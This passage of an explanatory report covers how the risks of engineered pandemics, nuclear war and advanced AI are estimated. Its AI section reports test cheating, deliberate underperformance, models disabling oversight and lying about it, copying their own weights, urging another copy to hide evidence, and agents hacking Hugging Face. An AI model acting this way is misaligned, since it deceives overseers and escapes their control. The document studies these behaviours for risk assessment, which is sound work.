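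The two sides also disagreed about what scientists could learn from the ferret experiments. If viruses that adapt to ferrets spread poorly in people, the experiments are less dangerous, but they are also less useful for identifying which natural viruses threaten humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only one experiment in four produces a virus dangerous to people. In that case, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who relied on the results to identify dangerous strains would be wrong three times out of four.

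Pandemics are one of the risks that Kuhlemann calls epistemically neat, but this calculation draws on several disciplines. Immunologists study how well the vaccine works, psychologists study human error, and epidemiologists model the spread. The calculation multiplies their results, so a mistake in any of them affects the answer.

### Estimating the risk of deliberate release

The record of biological attacks is short. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The crimes killed one person. Only one of the terrorist incidents was fatal: the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

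States have done more damage with biological weapons. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Historians have recorded 18 cases in the 85 years to 2000 in which states used, or may have used, such weapons. Dividing 18 by 85 gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of biological warfare per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved this because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers, which are infrequent.

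None of these events came close to causing extinction, so they tried three ways of estimating that risk. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent from a natural one. Nobody had tested how accurate the participants' probability judgements were.

Another estimate started from Gryphon Scientific's figures for laboratory accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled them to include deliberate misuse and multiplied them by four to include research outside the United States. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gave an annual risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷.

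They also extrapolated from power laws for past attacks and wars. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they took an α of 0.5 from earlier research and set x₀ at one death. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.0014 per cent. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks on that scale lead to extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 700,000.

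For wars, an α of 0.41 implies that 0.01 per cent of them kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of wars on that scale, and that a tenth of those lead to extinction. This gives an annual extinction risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million.

The terrorism estimate extrapolates far beyond its evidence. The deadliest biological attack in the terrorism count killed five people, and 5 billion deaths would be a billion times more. Setting x₀ at one death also means the calculation assumes one fatal attack a year, whereas the record contains about two in 43 years. Using the recorded rate would make the estimate about 20 times lower.

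Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the survey's 2 per cent gives an annual risk more than 100 times the highest modelled figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their numbers as rough, order-of-magnitude guesses, and the differences between them support that caution.

### Why past outbreaks say little about engineered pathogens

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing more people does not necessarily help them do so. Someone designing a pathogen as a weapon could aim for harm directly, so an engineered epidemic could be worse than any past natural one. A better statistical fit to data on natural epidemics would not capture this risk, because engineered epidemics would come from a different process.

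The frequency of attacks is also unlikely to stay constant. It depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and how many of them have the means, and both numbers can change within a few years. A war between great powers could bring back state programmes, while cheaper biotechnology could give small groups abilities that only states had before. Researchers have run a trial to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Attackers can also study a country's defences and plan around them.

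Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models leave out technological change, which they consider the main source of future risk. They also argue that a very low estimate should not reassure people if it is uncertain. If a funder is 90 per cent confident that the annual risk is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure the funder considers most likely. This argument works only if the funder has some reason to assign the higher risk a 10 per cent chance, and the historical record cannot provide one.

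### Tools for reducing the risk

Natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics need separate risk estimates, but many of the same tools reduce all three risks. A hospital that detects an unfamiliar illness early helps whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory or an attacker. Laboratory safety and DNA synthesis screening are more specialised.

Epidemiologists do most of the surveillance, looking for unusual patterns of illness. Veterinarians watch for disease in animals, and geneticists sequence samples to identify the pathogen. These methods are better at detecting an outbreak than at predicting one. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014 that nobody had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain in advance. Surveillance also depends on diplomacy, because countries have to share what they find. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement,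 but they left the detailed rules for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits to a later annex.

Immunologists develop vaccines, and manufacturers and regulators determine how quickly people can get them. Willis and colleagues recommend vaccinating against the most likely threats in advance and developing new vaccines and treatments faster. Advance vaccination works best against known pathogens. For a new pathogen, fast development matters more, since people may have only masks, distancing and quarantine until a vaccine arrives.

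Laboratory safety combines engineering, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, with research on human error. Governments can also restrict the most dangerous experiments. According to a 2025 history, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause the H5N1 experiments for 60 days, but did not end the pause until a year later. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes how the US government paused new funding for a wider group of experiments in October 2014, then lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new system of oversight. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

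DNA synthesis screening is a task for computational biologists and security specialists. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An attacker could look for a company that doesn't screen, so protection depends on lawmakers and agreement between countries as well as good software. Trump's 2025 order also required officials to revise the US government's screening framework.

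Social scientists and communication specialists study public trust. Willis and colleagues list greater confidence in the institutions that plan for pandemics as one way to make a pandemic less severe. Greater trust can help as much as a medical improvement. Fouchier cites an efficacy of about 65 per cent for influenza vaccines in healthy adults. If everyone took such a vaccine, it would directly prevent about 65 per cent of infections, but if only half did, it would prevent about 33 per cent. Immunologists can measure efficacy in a trial, but officials also need social scientists to estimate how many people will agree to take the vaccine.

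## How the risk of nuclear war is measured and reduced

A nuclear war would begin with someone's order, unlike the spread of a pathogen, which doesn't depend on anyone wanting it. The probability of that order depends on who is in power, what they want and what they believe about the other side, all of which can change within weeks. Researchers know a good deal about what one explosion does to a city, but much less about how likely a war is or what it would do to people thousands of kilometres from any target.

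### Why counting wars does not work

States have used nuclear weapons in only one war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) divides that one war by 72 years of nuclear weapons, which gives a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year, and explains why this is a poor estimate. In 1945 only the United States had the weapons, so it faced no threat of nuclear retaliation. The risk also changes with politics. Some experts thought that nuclear war between NATO and Russia became more likely during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015, which an average over seven decades cannot show. In addition, people can only observe a history that they survived, as with large asteroid impacts.

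Another option is to estimate the risk from the number of years without a nuclear war, as the electrical engineer Martin Hellman does in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022). He calculates that if the risk of a major nuclear war were 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without one would be about 1 in 400, so 10 per cent is almost certainly too high. But the same formula gives a 55 per cent chance of 60 years without one if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and 94 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. The record therefore does little to show which of these two rates is right, although over a century the chance of war would be 63 per cent at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower.

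### What near misses can show

Researchers can learn more from history by studying near misses. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape simulating an attack into a live computer in the US warning system. In 1980 a faulty chip set off alerts, and bomber crews prepared to take off. In 1995 Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a nuclear missile.

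Turning such a list into a probability requires judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about this. Baum and colleagues cite one study that finds many close calls and another that finds none since 1945, but they make no judgement of their own.

The best-known case shows how wide the disagreement can be. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, the submarine never came close to using it. In a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), Hellman suggests a probability of around 25 per cent, on the grounds that one of the two officers wanted to fire. That is weak evidence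 for an estimate, because a launch needed the consent of three officers, as Scouras notes elsewhere in the book, and counting officers does little to show how firmly any of them would have held out.

Near misses can also support opposite conclusions. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses records of low-level false alarms in the US warning system, which numbered about 1,000 between 1977 and 1983. Each alarm can be counted as a chance for disaster or as evidence that the safeguards work.

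### Hellman's chain of probabilities

In 2008 Hellman broke the path to a US-Russian nuclear war into steps, with the Cuban crisis as his pattern. Baum and colleagues write his model as

λ = λ₀ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

where λ is the number of such wars expected per year and λ₀ is the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis. P₁ is the chance that one of these events becomes a crisis like that of 1962, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this first use grows into a full-scale war.

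Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He counted three possible starting events in about 50 years, one of which became a crisis, so λ₀ was 0.06 and P₁ was 0.33. There are no historical data for the other two steps, so he assumed that P₂ and P₃ were each between 0.1 and 0.5. The product ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005 a year, or between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. Over a century this is a 2 to 39 per cent chance of full-scale war.

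That entire 25-fold range comes from the two numbers Hellman had to guess. The two historical numbers also contain less information than they seem to. Multiplying three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events gives one crisis in 50 years, so the number of starting events cancels out. He later merged the two steps. One crisis is very little to estimate a rate from. If such crises happened only once every 200 years on average, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of at least one in 50 years.

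Hellman called his 2008 range a lower bound because it covered only one way for a war to start. It is a lower bound only if his guesses for P₂ and P₃ were not too high.

By 2021 he had settled on a risk of about 1 per cent a year, meaning anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He ruled out 10 per cent because decades had passed without a nuclear war, and 0.1 per cent because humanity would then expect to last about 1,000 years under present policies. At one major crisis every 60 years, that would mean surviving about 17 crises, and he doubted that humanity could survive even 10.

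The argument depends on how dangerous one such crisis is. The table multiplies each of three estimates of the danger of the 1962 crisis by a rate of one crisis every 60 years.

| Chance that the crisis ends in nuclear war | Whose figure | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser | 0.02% |
| 10% | Hellman, as a minimum | 0.17% |
| 33–50% | President Kennedy, speaking of war in general | 0.6–0.8% |

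Hellman's minimum gives a result below the bottom of his range. False alarms and smaller crises would raise the result, and he thinks the true figure is above 10 per cent. But his estimate depends more on a judgement about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than on anything he could count.

In October 2022 Hellman compared the war in Ukraine to a game of Russian roulette with one pull of the trigger each year, a risk of about 17 per cent a year. At that rate, there would be a 58 per cent chance of no nuclear war in three more years of fighting, so the absence of one since then is only weak evidence against his figure.

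### Fault trees and common causes

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The analyst joins smaller failures with an AND gate if all of them must happen, and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and, if the failures are rare, adds their probabilities.

Suppose a false alarm leads to a launch only if two safeguards fail, and each fails once in 100 times. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a fault in a computer that both safeguards use, defeats both of them once in 1,000 times. The chance of joint failure is then

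0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

which is about eleven times as high. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. If engineers made each safeguard twice as reliable, the total would fall by only 7 per cent, whereas halving the rate of the shared cause would cut it by 45 per cent. Fouchier's estimate for laboratory accidents had the same weakness, since one unnoticed infection could defeat several of his precautions at once.

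Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for an inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. In the US system, the first sign of a missile triggers a conference of the warning staff. If satellites and radar both seem to show an attack, a higher-level conference follows. If confidence is high, the president joins a third conference and decides whether to launch. The president might have up to half an hour if the missiles came from another continent, but almost no time if they came from a submarine near the coast.

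When one sensor is checked against another, a false alarm gets through only if both safeguards fail, but a crisis can weaken both. Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis each country would save time by acting on evidence from just one type of sensor. They also treat an unresolved low-level alarm as dangerous only in a crisis. As a result, crises account for about half of the risk they calculate, even though they assume that crises occupy only a tiny fraction of the time.

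Their median estimate of the risk was 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Over a century, that interval runs from a 2 per cent chance of war to near certainty. When they assumed that no leader would believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent a year, with an interval from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the last steps in the tree, where Barrett and colleagues had no failures to count. They started by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the record. If a safeguard has held n times and never failed, this rule gives an average failure probability of 1/(n + 2). After 100 successes the figure is about 1 per cent, but after none it is 50 per cent, which reflects only the starting assumption. They point out that if there had been fewer false alarms, the safeguards would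 have passed fewer tests, so the estimated chance of failure per alarm would be higher, offsetting part of the benefit of having fewer alarms.

They also assumed that Russian systems work much like American ones and that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to particular results.

Baum and colleagues later widened the tree to cover every route to nuclear war they could identify. They divide wars into those in which a state knowingly strikes first and those in which it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack:

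λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that a given threat does. λ_F and P_F are the corresponding rate and chance for false beliefs that an attack has begun. The first branch has six scenarios, because a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis could each escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The second branch has eight scenarios, of which four involve a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, and four involve false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events, human error or faulty equipment.

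Baum and colleagues put no probabilities into the model because they thought the numbers would be mostly guesswork. The equation still shows why tension matters so much, since tension can raise all four terms at once. If a crisis tripled each term, the rate of nuclear war would rise ninefold.

### The National Academies' verdict and the spread of estimates

The US Congress required a study of how well risk analysis works for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies published the first volume, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, in 2023. Its committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that war could start through many interdependent routes. It also concluded that different methods suit different questions, and listed nine, from game theory to models of what each side would gain by striking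 first. The committee doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would be useful for policy, because it would be so uncertain.

The committee was more positive about narrower questions, such as how reliable a country's warheads are, or which of two investments would reduce a risk more. Analysts can often compare two options without knowing the absolute risk. They can also show which assumptions matter and what further evidence would help.

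For the second volume of the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a committee spent seven months in classified meetings to find out what US agencies do. It found that few of them assess the overall risk of nuclear war. The main exception was US Strategic Command, whose staff update a qualitative assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary daily. The official scope of that assessment leaves out accidental launches, minor conflicts and new technologies such as AI. The committee also found that other agencies either did not know about this work or dismissed it, so specialists on the same risk within one government were not using each other's results.

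Published estimates remain far apart. Willis and colleagues' 2024 review found estimates for this century from negligible to over 80 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year at the upper end. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, estimated the chance at 11 per cent over 40 years, or about 0.3 per cent a year, from just two crises. When Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed specialists in 2005 about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

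These estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Some are for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, others are for the use of a single weapon, and Lugar's question included terrorism. But researchers who ask the same question also get very different answers, because they have to use judgement to fill in the same missing probabilities.

### From explosions to famine

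Most of the people killed by a large nuclear war might live in countries that no missile hit. To estimate how many people would die, researchers need a chain of calculations. Military analysts choose a scenario, including the targets and the number and size of the weapons. Fire researchers then estimate how much soot the fires would produce, climate modellers estimate how much the soot would cool the planet, and crop scientists estimate how much of the harvest would be lost. Economists and nutrition researchers work out who would go hungry.

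Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled much of this chain in a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, starting with the soot in six scenarios. With 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, from a war between India and Pakistan using 100 small weapons, world calorie production fell by about 7 per cent. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, it fell by about 90 per cent within three to four years. They estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a US-Russian war. Both estimates assume that international food trade stops.

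The main dispute about nuclear winter is how high the soot would rise. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues, most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere of their climate model, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. But their simulated fires produced only 3.7 million tonnes, the vast majority of which stayed below about 12 kilometres, and the climate model showed no nuclear winter when they used that soot as the input.

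Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area held too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. So the two teams largely agree about how a given amount of high-altitude soot would affect the climate but disagree about the fires, and better climate models would not settle that disagreement.

Small errors early in the chain can become large ones later. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the amount of material that burns, multiplied by the share that turns into soot and the share of that soot that rises high enough. If researchers know each of these only to within a factor of three either way, and all the errors point the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is about a factor of seven. But the common-cause problem may arise here too, because a more intense fire could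 both burn more material and lift the soot higher.

Later steps in the estimate can enlarge or shrink an earlier error. A 7 per cent loss of calories might cause little famine if countries drew on their stores and shared food, or severe famine if exporters stopped selling abroad. Crop models cannot predict which would happen. Even 5 billion deaths would leave billions of survivors, so a researcher would also need to estimate whether they could recover before calling the war an existential catastrophe.

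*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) reviews the same chain and identifies gaps in the data and models for it. Some of these gaps exist because nobody has asked for the work. The National Academies reported in 2024 that the Defense Department's models of nuclear explosions concentrate on immediate military effects. The modellers had not been required to include most of the wider consequences. For example, glass broke at Hiroshima and Nagasaki over an area nearly 16 times as large as the area of serious structural damage, but Cold War planners saw little military significance in the resulting injuries and did not model them well.

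This chain is stronger evidence for interdisciplinary work than anything in planetary defence. Specialists working separately might not notice that the largest uncertainty in the famine estimate lay outside their own field.

### Arms control

Arms control has the clearest measurable result. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80 per cent from its Cold War peak, to about 13,000 weapons when the National Academies reported in 2023. Unilateral cuts and the end of the Cold War also contributed. Having fewer weapons limits the damage of the worst possible war, but not in proportion to the cuts, because attackers would still aim at the most valuable targets. Xia and colleagues found that a war with only 100 weapons would reduce the global food supply.

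The effect of arms control on the probability of war is harder to establish. Treaties can limit the weapons that make a surprise attack tempting, and inspections give each side a better idea of what the other has. Yet a state with very few weapons might fear losing all of them to a first strike, and so be quicker to use them. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* raises the more basic difficulty that deterrence works only if there is some risk of war, so a policy that removed the risk of escalation might also make aggression safer.

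New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China has never joined such a treaty.

### Command safeguards

States can also make a mistaken launch less likely. They can require several people to consent, as on the Soviet submarine in 1962, or wait for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack. Both safeguards take time, and a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to cut them short.

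Barrett and colleagues used their fault tree to test two ways of easing that pressure. The first keeps missile submarines far from the other country's coast, so that leaders have longer to check a warning. The second secretly lowers the alert level of nuclear forces half the time, so that an enemy can never know when to attack. The table gives the median risk of inadvertent war per year.

| Measure | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
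|---|---|---|---|
| Keep submarines away from the other's coast | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower the alert level half of the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The second result follows almost directly from Barrett and colleagues' assumption that a false alarm during lowered alert would never lead to a launch. Under that assumption, lowering the alert level half of the time removes about half of the risk. The submarine result is more informative because it depends on how long alarms take to resolve. Neither result includes any effect on deliberate attacks, which a lower alert level might make more tempting. A government would have to weigh the risk of a mistaken launch against the risk of a deliberate attack, and it has no reliable estimate of either.

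### Crisis communication

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. States can also tell each other about missile tests and avoid provocative exercises in tense periods. Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, alarmed the Soviet Union. Baum and colleagues recommend good communication so that all sides know when military activity is only an exercise.

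The evidence for these measures comes from case histories. Researchers can show that a misunderstanding made an incident more dangerous, but they can't rerun the incident with a better telephone line, and they don't know how many crises a timely call has prevented.

According to the National Academies, by 2022 the United States and Russia had ended nearly all contact between their nuclear scientists and nearly all military contact below the highest levels. India and Pakistan have little communication and few agreements for managing a conflict. In March 2022 a fault during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but its commanders could have interpreted the same launch very differently during a war.

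## How the risk from advanced AI is measured and reduced

Nobody can estimate the risk from advanced AI by counting past catastrophes, because there have been none. Even a longer record might not help much, since companies keep replacing their models with new ones that have different abilities. Researchers instead test what models can do, study how they behave, investigate incidents, and build threat models, which trace a path from a capability to a harm.

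Concerns about catastrophe from advanced AI fall into two broad kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to help carry out an attack, such as releasing a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisers included nominees from more than 30 countries, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

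In 2024 there was little evidence about how to measure or reduce the risk from advanced AI. In their assessment for RAND, Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. They thought researchers could describe the threat from far more general AI systems only through scenarios. They also pointed out that AI, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, has no physical effect of its own. It does harm through something else, such as a weapon, a computer network or a person's decision, so a model's abilities are only part of the risk.

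### Capability tests

In a capability test, evaluators give an AI model a set of tasks and score its answers according to a rule. They can then compare the score with those of people or earlier models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports some of its results as time horizons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length is the time a person would need, not the time the model takes.

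The calculation amounts to fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A model with a high score has a capability under test conditions, but people may not use that capability to cause harm, or may fail against real defences if they try. Low scores can also be misleading, because in some experiments models scored worse than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world.

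### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

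| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, partly because of the shape of the curve. If β were 0.6, for example, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at about 55 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours. The success rate would be 79 per cent for a horizon of 71 hours and 89 per cent for one of 270 hours. A moderate change in the success rate on long tasks can therefore produce a very large change in the horizon, especially once the estimate exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the test.

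None of the three scoring rules suits every purpose. An employer who wants honest work from a model would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control might see it as evidence of a dangerous skill, because a system that finds flaws in a test might also find flaws in the safeguards around it. But a model that finds a shortcut through a 20-hour task has not shown that it can do 20 hours of work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

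METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, because the long-term trend and other test scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on those test scores, which came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

### Studies of model behaviour

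A capable system can escape human control only if it also has a tendency to misbehave and an opportunity to cause harm. Behavioural studies address the tendency. A model can misbehave because developers reward it for something slightly different from what they want. In a 2017 experiment that Willis and colleagues describe, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it when a person watching through a camera thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin in a fixed place and kept going to that place after researchers moved the coin.

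Researchers study today's models by putting them in artificial situations and recording what they do. They may also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text that some models produce before answering. In one study, when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated system for overseeing them and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and parameters to a new server.

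These experiments show that a behaviour is possible, and sometimes how often it occurs under particular conditions, but they cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary use. They could overstate misbehaviour if they tell a model to succeed at all costs. They could also understate it, because models increasingly recognise tests. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced a chain of thought that speculated about whether its task was a test.

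METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

How much passing a safety test should reassure people depends on how often the test catches a model that conceals dangerous tendencies. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is concealing such tendencies, and that a safe model passes the test 95 per cent of the time. If a concealing model passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of concealment to about 3 per cent. If a concealing model passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19 per cent. Researchers do not know which case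 is closer to the truth for the most advanced models.

### The incidents of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* covers evidence published before December 2025. At that time, researchers had seen AI systems try to undermine oversight mostly in laboratories, and AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) could not operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. Part of that assessment was out of date by the summer of 2026.

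In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had also told METR about earlier incidents inside the company, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

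Investigators of such incidents start with records of what the agents did and the text they produced. From these they can reconstruct in detail a single failure in a real system, which no laboratory study can do. Finding the cause takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and it thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

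The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate for days, act outside their authorised limits and reach systems that their developer meant to keep them away from. But it was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because OpenAI could still contain the agents. A catastrophe would also require agents that could resist attempts to stop them, and the attack is little evidence of whether these agents could have done so. An agent's behaviour in a hacking test also does not show how it would behave in office work.

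The disagreement over the Cuban missile crisis could easily recur here, because people can agree about what happened and still disagree about how close it came to disaster. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. METR's concern about models learning to avoid detection gives some reason to take her view seriously, because if they do learn this, a lack of later warnings would not mean that the danger had passed.

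Researchers also cannot calculate a reliable annual rate from incident reports. They would need to know how many times agents had a similar opportunity and did nothing wrong. They would also have to assume that next year's models will behave like this year's, although developers change both the models and the safeguards after an incident.

### From a capability to a harm

A threat model lists each step between what an AI system can do and the harm that might follow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen and the consequence is mass death. The hazard alone is not a harm, because the same knowledge could help medical researchers.

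Chin also describes every risk with the same seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI system succeeds or malfunctions, and whether several agents interact. The appropriate tools depend on these features. For example, a company can reduce deliberate misuse by checking who its customers are, but this would do little to prevent an accident. This is a single framework in the weak sense that researchers ask the same questions about each risk but use different methods to answer them.

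METR used threat models to interpret its test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours and 42 minutes, which has no clear meaning for safety on its own. METR considered two ways AI could cause harm, by automating AI research or by copying itself and operating without permission, and judged that the model added little risk through either.

Some researchers go further and put numbers on each step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method by Malcolm Murray and others that can be reduced to

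expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray's team use historical data to estimate what these numbers would be without AI. Experts then use test scores to estimate how much AI would raise each one. If AI raised all four by half, the expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). Cyberattacks suit this method better than most AI risks because there are many past attacks to learn from. Loss of control has no such baseline. For example, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) analyses the chance that language models could take over the world, an event with no precedent.

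The formula can also go wrong as Fouchier's estimate for laboratory accidents did, by treating related steps as independent. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each of five steps has about a 3 per cent chance of completing them all if the steps are independent, but a 50 per cent chance if one underlying skill decides every step. Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities are likely to be closely related in this way, although most current risk models assume they are independent.

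### Fault trees and safety cases

Engineers had to estimate the risk of unprecedented disasters before AI existed. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes, and an event tree follows an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. Engineers use both to calculate the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of smaller failures that they can observe.

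The same diagrams can help AI developers find shared causes of failure, as they do for nuclear warning systems. For example, a second automated monitor might achieve little if it ran on the same AI model as the first.

But fault trees work best when engineers can list the ways a system may fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Failure rates are also hard to measure because an AI model, unlike a reactor valve, may behave differently when it recognises a test. The rate measured in tests could then be far lower than the rate in real use, and the error would carry through the whole tree.

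A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task or, if it can, that the safeguards would stop it. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately. For example, if the argument relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon being 11 hours, they could ask whether the argument would still hold if the time horizon were 270 hours.

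A safety case gives decision-makers a reasoned judgement, but not a probability. It also covers only the dangers it lists. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and quantitative risk models as complementary, with the risk model supplying evidence for the claims in the safety case.

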